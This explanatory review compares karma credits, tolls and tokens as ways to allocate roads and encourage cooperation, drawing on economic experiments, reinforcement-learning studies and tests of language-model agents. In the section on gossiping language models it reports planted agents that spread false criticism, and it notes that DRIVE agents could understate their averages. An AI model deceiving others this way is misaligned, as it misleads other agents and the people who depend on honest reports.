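- If everyone receives an equal share of the credits, CARMA reduces congestion as much as an optimal toll.
- Every group of commuters is better off in the long run than with no policy.
- The traffic assignment is equitable across income classes, meaning that a higher income doesn't bring better access to the road.

The first result comes from numerical analysis, and the other two from both analysis and simulation. *CARMA*'s measure of travel cost leaves out the toll that drivers pay, so its comparison with the toll covers only traffic. It doesn't show whether drivers would be better off with credits or with a toll whose revenue was returned to them.

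*CARMA* also finds that credits can outperform the toll if the designer chooses the redistribution well. According to Elokda and colleagues, each person's share of the redistributed credits can depend on when they travel, so a designer could give more credits to those who avoid the peak. But a road authority could also combine the toll with payments to drivers who avoid the peak. The advantage may therefore come from rewarding departure times, which a simple toll doesn't do, rather than from using credits.

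*CARMA* doesn't simulate tradable credits, which the authority hands out and drivers can sell to one another for cash. It argues against them on the grounds that richer drivers would buy up the access. A simulation would need drivers with different incomes to show how much that matters.

### Does willingness to pay measure need?

Tolls are easier for drivers to reason about than credits. A driver who sees a toll of $3.50 only has to decide whether the trip is worth that much today. With credits, she also has to guess what they will be worth to her next month. Elokda and colleagues accept that people can't be expected to do this constantly, and propose simple interfaces and software that bids on a driver's behalf. Unlike credits, tolls also raise money that can pay for buses or road repairs.

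Prices show how much people are willing to pay, and an auction can make it in everyone's interest to bid honestly. Elokda and colleagues accept this but deny that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Kenan Zhang, one of *CARMA*'s designers, says in the ETH Board's *New approach can reduce traffic congestion at no extra cost* that well-off people can pay to avoid the traffic, while people on lower incomes have to leave earlier or later.

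Zhang also says that operators need data about commuters' habits, for example from surveys, to set tolls, while CARMA needs none. This objection is weaker, because an operator can find the right toll without such data by raising it when the fast lane slows down and lowering it when the lane is half empty.

In a small example that illustrates the argument about income, half the drivers have high incomes and half have low incomes. On any day, half of each group is in a hurry, and the fast lane has room for half of all drivers. An urgent trip matters three times as much as an ordinary one to everyone, but high-income drivers will pay four times as much for the same benefit. They would pay $12 for the fast lane on an urgent day and $4 on an ordinary day, while low-income drivers would pay $3 and $1.

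At a toll of $3.50, high-income drivers use the fast lane every day and low-income drivers never do. With karma, we assume that the urgent drivers in both groups use it. The table shows the average daily gain per driver, valued at what each driver would pay for it.

| Scheme | Low-income drivers' share of the fast lane | Gain with a high income | Gain with a low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karma | 50% | $6.00 | $1.50 |
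| Toll, operator keeps the revenue | 0% | $4.50 | $0 |
| Toll, equal refunds | 0% | $6.25 | $1.75 |

Both groups prefer karma to a toll without refunds. But both groups, including the low-income drivers who never use the fast lane, prefer a toll with equal refunds to karma. Tradable credits have the same effect as the toll with refunds if everyone receives the same number and the credits for one trip sell for $3.50. The low-income drivers sell all their credits and receive $1.75 a day on average. Banning sales would force them to keep credits they would rather exchange for cash.

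This is the best argument for prices, and the karma papers' objection that the wealthy would still have better access doesn't fully answer it. Someone who thinks access to a public road shouldn't depend on income can reasonably accept that objection, even if the sellers are happy with the deal. A low-income driver who sells her place on the morning of a job interview may do so only because she needs the money for rent. But anyone who judges the schemes by what drivers would choose should prefer the refunds.

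The argument also depends on the operator paying the refunds. If the operator spends the revenue on something that low-income drivers don't use, those drivers gain nothing and lose access to the lane. A credit system automatically returns the credits it collects because the operator has no other use for them.

Prices and credits select different drivers only when the gap in income is larger than the gap in urgency. If an urgent trip were five times as important as an ordinary one, low-income drivers would pay up to $5 when in a hurry, while high-income drivers would still pay no more than $4 on an ordinary day. A toll of $4.50 would then admit the urgent drivers from both groups, as karma does.

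Manhattan's congestion charge shows that a large American city can charge for its busiest roads, but only after rejected proposals, protests and lawsuits. The actual charge is $9, and Elokda and colleagues describe even the $15 first proposed as a conservative estimate of the price needed to eliminate congestion. The optimal toll in simulations may therefore be higher than a real government would dare to charge.

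Tolled express lanes, which California and other states already have, are a closer match for CARMA than citywide charges because drivers can still use the other lanes for free. They have also caused less controversy, although critics call them "Lexus lanes". Credits might be more popular than tolls, but nobody has yet tried CARMA on a real road.

### Why the choice of measure decides the result

In the example with two incomes, whether the toll or karma produces more total travel benefit depends on the unit. For one driver from each group, ignoring all payments, the toll produces $8 of benefit a day and karma produces $7.50. If an ordinary trip instead counts as one unit of need and an urgent trip as three, whatever the driver's income, the toll produces 2 units a day and karma produces 3.

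Nash welfare multiplies the gains instead of adding them, so it doesn't require a common unit, but the result still depends on whether money counts as a gain. If only travel counts, any toll that keeps low-income drivers out of the lane scores zero, and karma scores higher. If refunds count too, the toll scores 6.25 × 1.75, or about 10.9, and karma scores 6 × 1.5, or 9.

Elokda and colleagues support Nash welfare with an example that divides the 9,000 drivers into four groups with the same average urgency but different patterns. Drivers in one group have an urgency of 2 every day, while those in another have an urgency of 9 one day in eight and 1 on the other days.

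A planner who maximises the total urgency of drivers in the fast lane never admits the steady drivers, who plan ahead and are never in a great hurry, because enough other drivers always have more urgent trips that day. A planner who maximises long-run Nash welfare gives every group some benefit. The occasionally urgent drivers give up most of their places at other times for more places around nine o'clock, while the steady drivers get fewer places at the most popular times and more at all the others.

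In this example, karma bidding can lead self-interested drivers to the same allocation without a planner. Elokda and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever a technical condition they call Nash balance holds. In one simple case, places are so scarce that drivers get them only at their own highest level of urgency.

The condition can fail when members' urgent needs follow different patterns. With a single resource and equal rights, karma gives everyone the same share of places over time, while Nash welfare might be higher if some people had larger shares. Elokda and colleagues argue that no system of voluntary bids is likely to produce those unequal shares, because people with smaller shares would exaggerate how often their needs were urgent.

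That is a good reason not to let drivers' own claims determine who gets more, but a weaker reason to think that the resulting allocation is best. The parent with the sick child may need the road more than other drivers, and Nash welfare is designed not to count that difference, even if a hospital letter could prove it.

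## Simulations of reciprocity among learning agents and language models

Learning agents have to find a good strategy by trial and error, whereas the simulated commuters who bid karma for the fast lane follow the best strategy from the start. If each agent learns only from its own reward, the group usually ends up refusing to help. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adjusting the agents' rewards and giving the agents records of what others have done.

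### Tokens that change the reward

Thomy Phan and colleagues introduced mutual acknowledgment token exchange (MATE) in 2022. It adds a short exchange of messages after every action, which Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIATE*, describe as follows:

1. *Request.* Each agent checks whether it is doing at least as well as it expected. If so, it sends every neighbour a token, which adds a fixed amount *x* to the neighbour's reward.
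2. *Response.* Each agent that received a token checks again, now counting the token. If it is doing at least as well as expected, it sends back a token worth +*x*, and otherwise one worth −*x*.
3. *Learning.* Each agent learns from its original reward plus the tokens it received.

Suppose two agents each lose 1 point if both cooperate and 2 points if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Without tokens, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. With tokens worth 1, two cooperators each receive a request and a favourable response, so each ends up with +1 instead of −1. A lone defector also sends a token, but the cooperator is still doing worse than it expected and sends back −1. The defector ends up with −1 and the cooperator with −2. An agent that defects against a cooperator therefore ends up 2 points worse off than if it had cooperated,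 while against a defector both choices give the same score.

An agent can't save these tokens, spend them later or pass them on, as it could with credits, and it gives up nothing by sending one. Two cooperators create 4 new points between them. The tokens matter only because the designer adds them to the reward each agent learns from, much as Altruistic Ride Sharing makes drivers value points. An owner who cared only about the original reward would have no reason to train an agent this way.

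The size of the token also has to suit the game. If every loss in the example were ten times as large, a token worth 1 would be too small, and agents would again get more reward by defecting. MEDIATE therefore lets each agent adjust its token as its estimate of future rewards changes. The agents then average the sizes of their tokens, using a method that hides each agent's size from the others. Averaging helps because cooperation falls when agents use tokens of different sizes.

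Altmann and colleagues tested MEDIATE in a game where each coin has the colour of one agent, its owner, but any agent can take it at the owner's expense. With two agents and small rewards, 50% of the coins went to their owners without tokens, as expected if agents ignored colour. A fixed token of 1 raised this to 69%, and the two versions of MEDIATE raised it to 93% and 97%. With six agents, the figures were 16% without tokens, 39% with the fixed token, and 41% and 50% with MEDIATE.

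Tokens didn't help in Harvest, a game in which apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. The group earned 1,220 points without tokens, 1,177 with the fixed token and at most 1,232 with MEDIATE. The difference between MEDIATE and no tokens is within the margin of error.

A later protocol called DRIVE has no fixed token. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, have each agent that is doing at least as well as expected send its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this figure from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. (With several neighbours, only the lowest difference counts.)

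If one agent in the example keeps exploiting the other, it reports a reward of 0 and the other returns −3. Their rewards swap, so the defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other agent does, and this remains true if all the rewards grow or shrink together. When the rewards changed during training, agents using MATE cooperated much less in all but one case, while those using DRIVE kept cooperating or soon resumed.

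However, DRIVE relies on honest reports. Under its formula, an agent can raise its adjusted reward and lower its neighbour's by understating its average. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false responses could undermine cooperation and suggest random audits as a possible remedy.

### Reputation among agents that learn

A reputation system lets agents see how others have behaved, without changing the rewards. Whether agents learn to reciprocate then depends largely on the rule for assessing their reputations, also called a social norm.

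In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) simulate a majority group of 45 agents and a minority group of 5. In each interaction, one agent can give up 1 point so that another gains 10. The agents use Q-learning, so each keeps a running estimate of the reward from helping and from refusing in each situation. A situation is defined by whether the recipient's reputation is good or bad and whether the two agents belong to the same group. When an agent receives help, it counts the benefit towards its own last action, so it can learn that a good reputation brings help.

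Under a norm called stern judging, an agent earns a good reputation by helping someone with a good reputation or refusing to help someone with a bad one. Doing the opposite in either case earns a bad reputation. If the Bells babysat for a household of known free riders, they would damage their own reputation.

Stern judging led to high levels of both cooperation and fairness. Smit and Santos measure fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's. When the system applied stern judging within groups and image scoring between them, some populations still learned to cooperate fairly, but in many others only the majority received the benefits. A designer who checked only the overall cooperation rate could miss this, because nine in ten agents belonged to the majority.

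In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) finds a similar pattern among 500 Q-learners without groups. The agents learned to cooperate under stern judging and under simple standing, where the only bad act is to refuse someone in good standing. They all ended up defecting under image scoring, which penalises an agent for refusing a free rider.

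Even a good norm needs enough agents to act on it. Once a critical mass of agents helped only those in good standing, the rest quickly did the same. This critical mass was smaller under stern judging than under simple standing. Whether a population reached it depended on details of the learning algorithm, which may explain why some earlier studies were more pessimistic about reputation. A central system also judges every act in these simulations, so they show what agents can learn from a nearly complete record but don't address who would keep that record.

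### Language models that gossip

Language models can reason about reputation from a description of the game, without thousands of rounds of practice. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tell agents built on eight models to maximise their own long-term gain. In the main game, one agent can give up some of its own payoff to give another a larger benefit. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, and no pair meets twice, so direct reciprocity is impossible. When gossip is allowed, the recipient posts a public message, in one of five tones, about how the other agent behaved.

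The table shows how often agents helped when the game had no known end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model, but the experiment was small. Each figure averages five runs, and each agent decided only four times per run whether to help. The three lowest figures with gossip have standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points.

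When the agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models (the bottom four in the table) mostly refused to help, even when agents could gossip. Game theory predicts this for selfish players, because nobody has a reason to help in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on. Some of the chat models kept helping.

Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that never helped anyone but praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

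Cooperation fell sharply when a 1 or 0 replaced the gossip messages and the agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals. Even with an agreed meaning, several models cooperated less than they did with gossip. Language models may therefore need an explanation of a bare number before they can use it, although the test used separate ratings rather than a running score.

### Reputation against repetition and payment

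Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compare several ways of getting language models to cooperate. They use Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models play against each other in four games:

- In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2.
- In the *public goods game*, three players choose whether to pay into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally.
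- In the *trust game*, one player chooses whether to invest with another, who chooses whether to share the returns.
- In the *traveller's dilemma*, two sellers set prices, and each has a reason to undercut the other slightly.

With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players change partners every round and see what each new partner did in its last three rounds. A fuller version of the record also shows how that partner's earlier partners behaved.

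Mediation and contracts both rely on binding commitments. A mediator acts for every player who delegates to it, under a plan that all of them can see, such as "cooperate if everyone delegates". A contract makes players pay one another according to what they do, while mediation involves no payments between players. In both cases, the models write the proposals and vote on them.

The first column of results shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved across all four games. The other two are cooperation rates, worked out from the average payoffs. (This is possible in these two games because every act of cooperation adds the same amount to the total.)

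| Mechanism | Share of possible gain | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 3% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 32% | 41% | 17% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | 36% | 10% |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 47% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 88% |

Contracts did best overall and had their clearest lead in the public goods game. In the trust game, repetition did better than contracts, with an average payoff of 9.3 out of 10 compared with 8.7.

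Payments may explain little of the success of contracts. Mediation did nearly as well without them, and it fell behind largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned more, mediation, contracts and repetition all ended at 99% or 100% of the possible gain. They couldn't run this test on reputation. Contracts also benefited because the game automatically enforced every payment, in the same points that the models were trying to maximise.

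Reputation worked poorly partly because the models hardly rewarded good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. More information made the results worse, although in theory a player needs the fuller record to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

Several differences could explain why reputation worked so much better in the gossip study than in CoopEval. Messages in the gossip study contained a judgement as well as a record of the act. Its agents also had more reason to care about the future, since each round counted for 99% as much as the one before, compared with 80% in CoopEval. CoopEval also mixed strong and weak models, so a few defectors could damage every agent's record. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most.

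Neither study is a good guide to how people would behave. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) takes 20% to 50% as the normal range of human cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Every language model it covers either cooperates far more often than that or never cooperates.

### Credits against reputation in a population model

Ferraciolli, Renzini and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil's Dung*, argue that money is a form of reciprocity because it shows that its holder has helped others. Their money is a credit in the sense used here. It buys only help, and help always costs one unit.

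They simulate 500 agents, divided equally at first among five strategies:

- *Unconditional cooperators* always help.
- *Defectors* never help.
- *Direct reciprocators* refuse a partner who has refused them, and then forgive that partner.
- *Indirect reciprocators* help anyone with a positive image score.
- *Credit users* help anyone who pays them one credit.

At each step, every agent meets a random partner and decides whether to help. One agent then gets a chance to change its strategy and is more likely to choose a strategy that has just done well. Each simulation lasts 30,000 steps. The benefit of help ranges from 1.25 to 100 times its cost, and the supply ranges from 0.25 to 500 credits per agent.

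Credit users take over in nearly all of these conditions. All agents start with the same chance of holding credits, so at first credit users help all kinds of partner and earn a good reputation. But only credit users ask for payment, so they gradually accumulate the credits. They then stop helping everyone else, while reciprocators keep helping them until the credit users' reputation falls. Credit users also take over when there are no reciprocators to exploit. Without credit users, reciprocators can take over only if the benefit of help is large enough compared with its cost.

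Credit users can take over a population without cooperating much. With one credit for every four agents, at most a quarter of them can pay at any moment, so most requests fail. Adding credits raises the cooperation rate until nearly every request succeeds.

Too many credits can destroy cooperation when the benefit of help is only about twice its cost or less. Defectors in this model start with so many credits that they can buy help for a long time without giving any, and their strategy spreads. In the models of Kash and colleagues, cooperation crashes because members stop working when they already hold enough credits, whereas credit users in this model never have enough. Giving newcomers generous starting balances could cause both problems.

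The simulation by Ferraciolli and colleagues makes reciprocity look weaker than it needs to be. Reciprocators have perfect information and unlimited memory, but the indirect reciprocators use plain image scoring, the norm under which Chiva Gil's learners all ended up defecting. Stern judging or simple standing might have done better. Direct reciprocators rarely get to reciprocate, because an agent is asked to help any particular partner only about once in 500 steps, and that partner gets a chance to change strategy about as often.

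Credits work perfectly in the model, where nobody forges or steals them, opens a second account or disputes a payment. The model therefore shows that credits can outperform simple forms of reciprocity among strangers if somebody keeps a reliable ledger. It doesn't show how credits compare with changing prices, because the price of help is fixed.

### Language models with a stored balance

No study from 2026 appears to test language-model agents that earn credits by serving one another and spend them to receive services, though three projects come close.

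*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) gives a model a scenario in which it is one of many instances, each with its own credit balance. An instance pays 10 credits per round for computing and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It can choose work that also gives another instance a chance to earn credits, but each earns them by completing its own assignment, not by helping the other.

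Agents in *The Energy Society* (2026) earn energy by solving problems and use it whenever they generate text. They can give energy away, and an agent that runs out stays inactive until another agent donates some. The recipient might return the favour but has no obligation to.

The scheme most like a credit system doesn't involve language models. *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (2026) deals with software agents whose planned routes conflict, for example in a warehouse. Which agent has to change its route depends on how much worse a new route would be for each agent and how much karma each one holds. The agent that changes its route gains karma, and the other loses karma. An agent that has given way often is therefore less likely to have to again, as under the lowest-balance rule, but an agent with a low balance can still keep its route if its detour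 would be bad enough.

One network design lets computers that run language models earn credits by handling one another's requests, but its members are the computers, not the models. A more direct test would be to rerun CoopEval with the same models and games, replacing the reputation record with a credit balance.

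## Laboratory experiments with people

The simulated commuters who bid karma for the fast lane always know how much to bid. An experiment can show how much worse the system works when real people have to guess their bids and make mistakes.

### Karma with human bidders

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, ran the first controlled experiment on karma. They recruited 400 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in 20 groups of 20. Everyone started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. After some practice, each group played 50 rounds:

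1. The computer paired participants at random and told each of them their own urgency, but nothing about their opponent's urgency or balance.
2. Both had ten seconds to submit a sealed bid.
3. The higher bidder won, added their urgency to their score and paid their bid. Chance decided ties.
4. The system shared the payments equally among the whole group, except for anyone already at the cap.

A higher score meant higher pay, and participants earned $9.61 on average.

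The experiment compared two patterns of urgency, both with an average of 3. In half of the groups, a participant's urgency was 5 in about half of the rounds and 1 in the rest. In the other groups, it was 9 in about a quarter of the rounds and 1 in the rest. The experiment also compared two bidding schemes. Participants in some groups could bid any whole number of credits up to their balance, while those in other groups could only bid either zero or half their balance.

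The benchmarks are again a coin toss, which gives each pair an average of 3 points per round, and an all-knowing planner. Under the first pattern, at least one of the two is urgent 75% of the time, so the planner would average 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4 points, a third more than the coin toss. Under the second, the same calculation gives 4.5 points, 50% more than the coin toss. The table compares these limits with what the groups achieved.

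| Urgency | Permitted bids | Average gain over a coin toss | Range across five groups | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often 5 | Nothing or half | 5.1% | 2.1% to 9.7% | 33% |
| Often 5 | Any | 5.4% | 0.8% to 9.1% | 33% |
| Sometimes 9 | Nothing or half | 10.7% | 3.3% to 17.3% | 50% |
| Sometimes 9 | Any | 8.3% | −0.9% to 13.5% | 50% |

Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than the coin toss, so karma works even among people who have never seen it. But on average they captured less than a fifth of the possible gain, while bidders who followed the theory would have captured nearly all of it.

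Participants' main mistake was bidding too much when little was at stake. They bid a median of 4 credits when their need was urgent and 3 when it was not. Someone who wins without an urgent need may take the resource from a person who needs it more, and has fewer credits left for rounds when their own need is urgent. The most successful tenth of participants bid roughly as the theory recommends, while the least successful tenth bid about the same whether or not their need was urgent.

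Participants whose bids were off by one credit on average gained almost as much as the theory predicts, and those who were off by two gained roughly half as much. In most versions, even those who were off by three did better than a coin toss.

Practice made no clear difference. The median participant gained 11% over a coin toss in the first half of the game and 12% in the second. These medians are higher than the group averages because some participants did very badly. Training may help more. When 28 graduate students from a game theory class played one version, their median gain was 37%, compared with 13% for the online participants.

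Elokda and colleagues therefore see the online results as a lower bound on what karma can achieve. That is reasonable as far as skill is concerned, but the participants were paid for good scores, and the researchers tried to stop anyone from taking part twice. Members of a real system might be less attentive, and some might open a second account.

The choice of bidding scheme made no significant difference either. A designer could therefore give members a single button to mark a need as urgent and let the system set the bid, at least if needs are either urgent or not. With more levels of urgency, members would need more than two possible bids.

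### Who gained

Elokda and colleagues report that 90% of participants did better with karma than with random allocation. This figure compares ranks rather than individuals. The researchers sorted participants into tenths by how well they did, then compared each tenth with the same tenth in simulated coin tosses. The median participant in the third-lowest tenth scored 2% below the average result of coin tosses, but this counts as an improvement because the same tenth in the simulation was 13% below that average.

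Only the lowest tenth did worse with karma than with coin tosses, and it consisted largely of people who had dropped out. Twenty-three of the 400 participants did so, and the computer bid zero for them from then on. Without them, the lowest tenth did about as well with karma as with coin tosses.

The researchers had planned to measure fairness by how widely scores varied. They dropped this measure because it would rate a scheme in which everyone does equally badly above one in which everyone does better by different amounts. The change was reasonable, but the 90% figure therefore doesn't come from the test they had registered in advance.

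Elokda and colleagues also simulated two alternatives to karma. One was strict turn-taking, which ignores urgency and so produced about the same total as a coin toss, though outcomes were more even across participants. By the same comparison of ranks, 80% of participants did better with karma than with turn-taking, or 90% excluding dropouts.

The other alternative was to ration urgent requests. Each member gets a fixed number to use over the 50 rounds, and if that number matches how often the member has an urgent need, the result is close to the best possible. Elokda and colleagues deliberately simulated a mismatch, in which members with about 25 urgent needs could make only 12 urgent requests, and members with about 12 could make 25. Rationing still achieved about half of the possible gain, far more than people achieved with karma.

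This comparison is unfair to karma, because the simulated members were as honest as their ration allowed, while the karma bidders were real people who made mistakes. However, people have also done well with rationing. Elokda and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Engelmann and Grimm in which participants had 20 tokens to spend over 40 rounds and came close to the best possible result. The experimenters had matched the ration to how often participants were urgent, which a real designer may not be able to do. Where needs are regular and well known, a simple ration could well work better than bidding. Karma is more suitable where needs are irregular or not well known, or where the system has no natural end date.

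No participants in the karma experiment bid with money, so it can't show whether karma is better or worse than prices. Money would probably have worked well. Points were converted to dollars at the same rate for everyone in a group, so participants with urgent needs would have been willing to pay five or nine times as much as the others. Participants were told in the introduction that money "tends to favor the wealthy", but the experiment didn't include the differences in wealth that would make this a problem.

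### Tokens against unrecorded help

Economists have used a simpler game to test whether strangers help one another more when the recipient can give a token in return. The experimenters call these tokens money, but they are also credits, because participants earn them by giving help, spend them on receiving it, and can't exchange them for cash.

Camera and Casari (2014), in *The Coordination Value of Monetary Exchange*, studied 80 students in groups of four. In each period, the computer randomly split the group into pairs and chose one person in each pair who could help the other. If she refused, both received 8 points, and if she helped, she received 2 and the other person received 20. The game had a 93% chance of continuing after each period, so it lasted about 14 periods on average. Everyone then joined a new group. Participants never knew whom they were paired with.

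In theory, people can keep helping each other without tokens. If everyone who is refused help stops helping for good, refusals will spread until nobody helps, and that prospect should deter people from refusing. In practice, participants without tokens helped 48% of the time. After a refusal, they helped much less for a long time, which punished people who had done nothing wrong.

Other participants played with four tokens per group, and no one could hold more than two. Tokens left the overall rate of help almost unchanged, at 47%, but strongly affected who received it. Participants helped 61% of the time when a token could change hands and 12.5% of the time when it couldn't. Tokens couldn't change hands in about a third of all meetings, because the recipient had none or the helper already had two.

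Tokens had some benefit here, because free riders earned less without the whole group having to stop helping. Participants who helped less than 40% of the time earned less than similar participants in groups without tokens, while those who helped more often earned more.

But tokens also did harm, because people can run out through bad luck. Someone who starts with two tokens and needs help three times in a row can't pay for the third favour. That person would have had almost an even chance of getting help in a group without tokens, but hardly anyone in a group with tokens would help without payment. A babysitting group of four households could have the same problem if one household had several emergencies in a row.

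Participants also helped less when they already held tokens, doing so 67% of the time with none, 43% with one and 18% with two. The cap can explain the last figure, because someone with two tokens couldn't accept a third. The drop from none to one is more informative, and fits the idea behind threshold strategies that each additional credit is worth less.

It also suggests that participants helped because they wanted the token for later, and didn't treat tokens mainly as a sign of good character. If they had wanted to reward people who helped others, their own token count shouldn't have mattered. Helpers who were already at the cap also barely favored recipients with a token, helping them 15% of the time, compared with 12% for recipients without one.

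### Larger groups and negotiated prices

Tokens matter more in larger groups. In *Money and trust among strangers*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) varied group size and found that participants without tokens helped less as groups grew, even though full co-operation was possible in theory at every size. With tokens, the rate of help remained stable.

The groups ranged from two to 32 people, according to a news report reposted on Financial Cryptography, which also says that "even an artificial currency reduced their natural generosity". Before participants had tokens, all their help was unconditional. Afterwards, giving help in return for a token replaced giving it freely. This is a loss in a very small group, where tokens add little. In a pair, for example, each person knows who refused last time and can reciprocate directly. Direct reciprocity is harder in a group of 32, where a participant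 may wait a long time to meet the same person again and wouldn't recognise them.

In these games, a favour always costs one token. In *Gift Exchange versus Monetary Exchange* (Duffy and Puzzello, 2013), participants set the price themselves. They played in groups of six or 14, and each started with eight tokens. In each period, participants were randomly paired, and one member of each pair asked the other to produce a certain amount of a good, offering any number of tokens in return. The other could only accept or refuse. Everyone then met in a market where they could buy or sell a second good for tokens, so those who had run low could earn more.

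Another set of groups played without tokens, so those who asked had nothing to offer. The table shows the averages. The last column gives the group's total gain as a share of what it would have gained if every pair had traded the ideal amount of 6 units.

| Group | Requests accepted | Units per accepted request | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 members, no tokens | 51% | 1.2 | 27% |
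| 6 members, tokens | 51% | 4.2 | 43% |
| 14 members, no tokens | 40% | 1.2 | 21% |
| 14 members, tokens | 41% | 3.5 | 31% |

Tokens did not change the share of requests that members accepted, but they tripled the size of the favours and increased the total benefit by about half. People will do a small favour for a stranger for nothing but want a token before doing a big one. Measuring only the share of requests accepted would have shown no effect.

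The first comparison was flawed because groups without tokens couldn't use the market and instead played a game in which they could contribute to a common good. Duffy and Puzzello ran further sessions with 14 members in which the second stage was the same with and without tokens, and tokens still raised the total benefit.

Even with tokens, the groups achieved less than half of the possible gain. Members who asked for favours often wanted too much or offered too little, and the others turned them down. This is a drawback of letting members set prices. A fixed price avoids haggling, but members then can't offer more for a bigger favour.

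### Can a record do the same work?

Tokens have some advantages over unrecorded help, but a group could also keep a record of help. The economist Narayana Kocherlakota proved in 1998 that a full record can replace money.

Suppose the four babysitting households use tokens and then lose them all. If everyone can see the full history of who sat for whom, they can work out how many tokens each household would have had. They can then carry on as before by sitting only for households that could have paid.

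The record can also distinguish a household that has run out of tokens after three emergencies from one that has never babysat for anyone, which a token balance cannot.

The proof shows what a group could do with a record, but people may not do it. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020) tested this in *Money is more than memory* with 456 students in groups of eight. Participants alternated between being able to help and needing help, and were randomly paired again each period. Helping took 6 points from the helper and gave the recipient 16. Each participant played five games of at least 20 periods, and no two participants played together in more than one game.

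The main comparison was between three versions:

- *No record.* Participants could only decide whether to help.
- *Tokens.* Each group had four tokens, which started with the four people who needed help first. Participants could make help conditional on a token, but they couldn't borrow any.
- *Score.* Each participant had a number that rose by one when they helped and fell by one when they received help. It could go below zero. A partner could see only whether it was positive.

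In every version, participants also learned after each period whether all four pairs had done the same thing, so they could often tell that somebody had refused, but not who.

Without a record, the rate of help fell from 59% in the first game to 47% in the last. Both the score and the tokens led to more help in the long run, and the tokens worked significantly better than the score.

Groups with tokens started well below groups with no record, but gained about 11 percentage points on them with each new game and finished well ahead. A single short game could therefore have led to the opposite conclusion. The slow start also suggests that tokens didn't work only because people are used to money, since they should then have worked from the first game.

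### Why the score did worse

With the score, generous participants built up large surpluses while free riders ran up large debts. Suppose the Dunns never babysit for anyone but ask the Archers to sit for them. Under the score, the Archers gain the same point they would for helping a household that does its share, so they have no reason to refuse, and the Dunns go further into debt. With tokens, the Dunns have nothing to pay with. If the Archers sit anyway, they receive nothing and may be unable to pay a sitter for their own next evening out.

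Using tokens therefore penalizes free riders and anyone who helps them, without anybody having to judge who deserves help. To check this explanation, Bigoni and colleagues ran a version in which recipients could always reward a helper with a token, even if they had never earned one. They report that the results support their view that tokens work because their supply is limited. This version had only 48 participants, so the evidence is weaker than for the main comparison. In another version, participants who had both tokens and scores relied on the tokens and stopped basing their decisions on the scores.

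The paper's title is stronger than this result supports. Kocherlakota's argument concerns a record detailed enough to identify those who broke the rules, while participants in the experiment saw only whether a score was positive. Bigoni and colleagues had a good reason to hide the exact score, which could have revealed who a partner was. But they note that the most effective records in earlier experiments helped people tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Their record did not, so the experiment doesn't show that tokens work better than the best kind of reputation system.

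Like the scores, the tokens were entries in a computer. A designer could get much the same result by changing one rule of the score, so that anyone at zero must give help before receiving any. The experiment is therefore better read as a comparison of two reciprocity scores, one that allows unlimited debt and one that allows none. It gives reason for caution about models that let balances fall without limit, in which a household that always claims to be busy still gets a sitter.

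People may also be unwilling to pay to keep or consult a record. In a 2011 version of their paper, Camera and Casari described two more treatments with groups of four. In one, recipients could pay 1 point to report whether their partner had helped. They did so 24.5% of the time, and the rate of help was 37.5%, lower than with no record. In the other, the system kept an accurate record of each person's last six periods, and helpers could pay 1 point to look at it. They did so 12% of the time, and the rate of help was about 49%, much the same as with no record.

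The price of a report was low compared with the 12 points a recipient gained from help, but a report mainly benefits other people, so participants had little reason to pay for it. A token avoids this problem because the helper wants it and will insist on getting it. An automatic ledger also avoids it if the balances are free and easy for members to see.

### Evidence for cash or for credits?

The experimenters present these results as an explanation of why societies use money, but the results are at least as relevant to credits. The tokens are worthless outside the game, nobody can buy them with wages, and participants get more only by providing something to others. Credits work the same way in a babysitting co-op that hands out three to each household.

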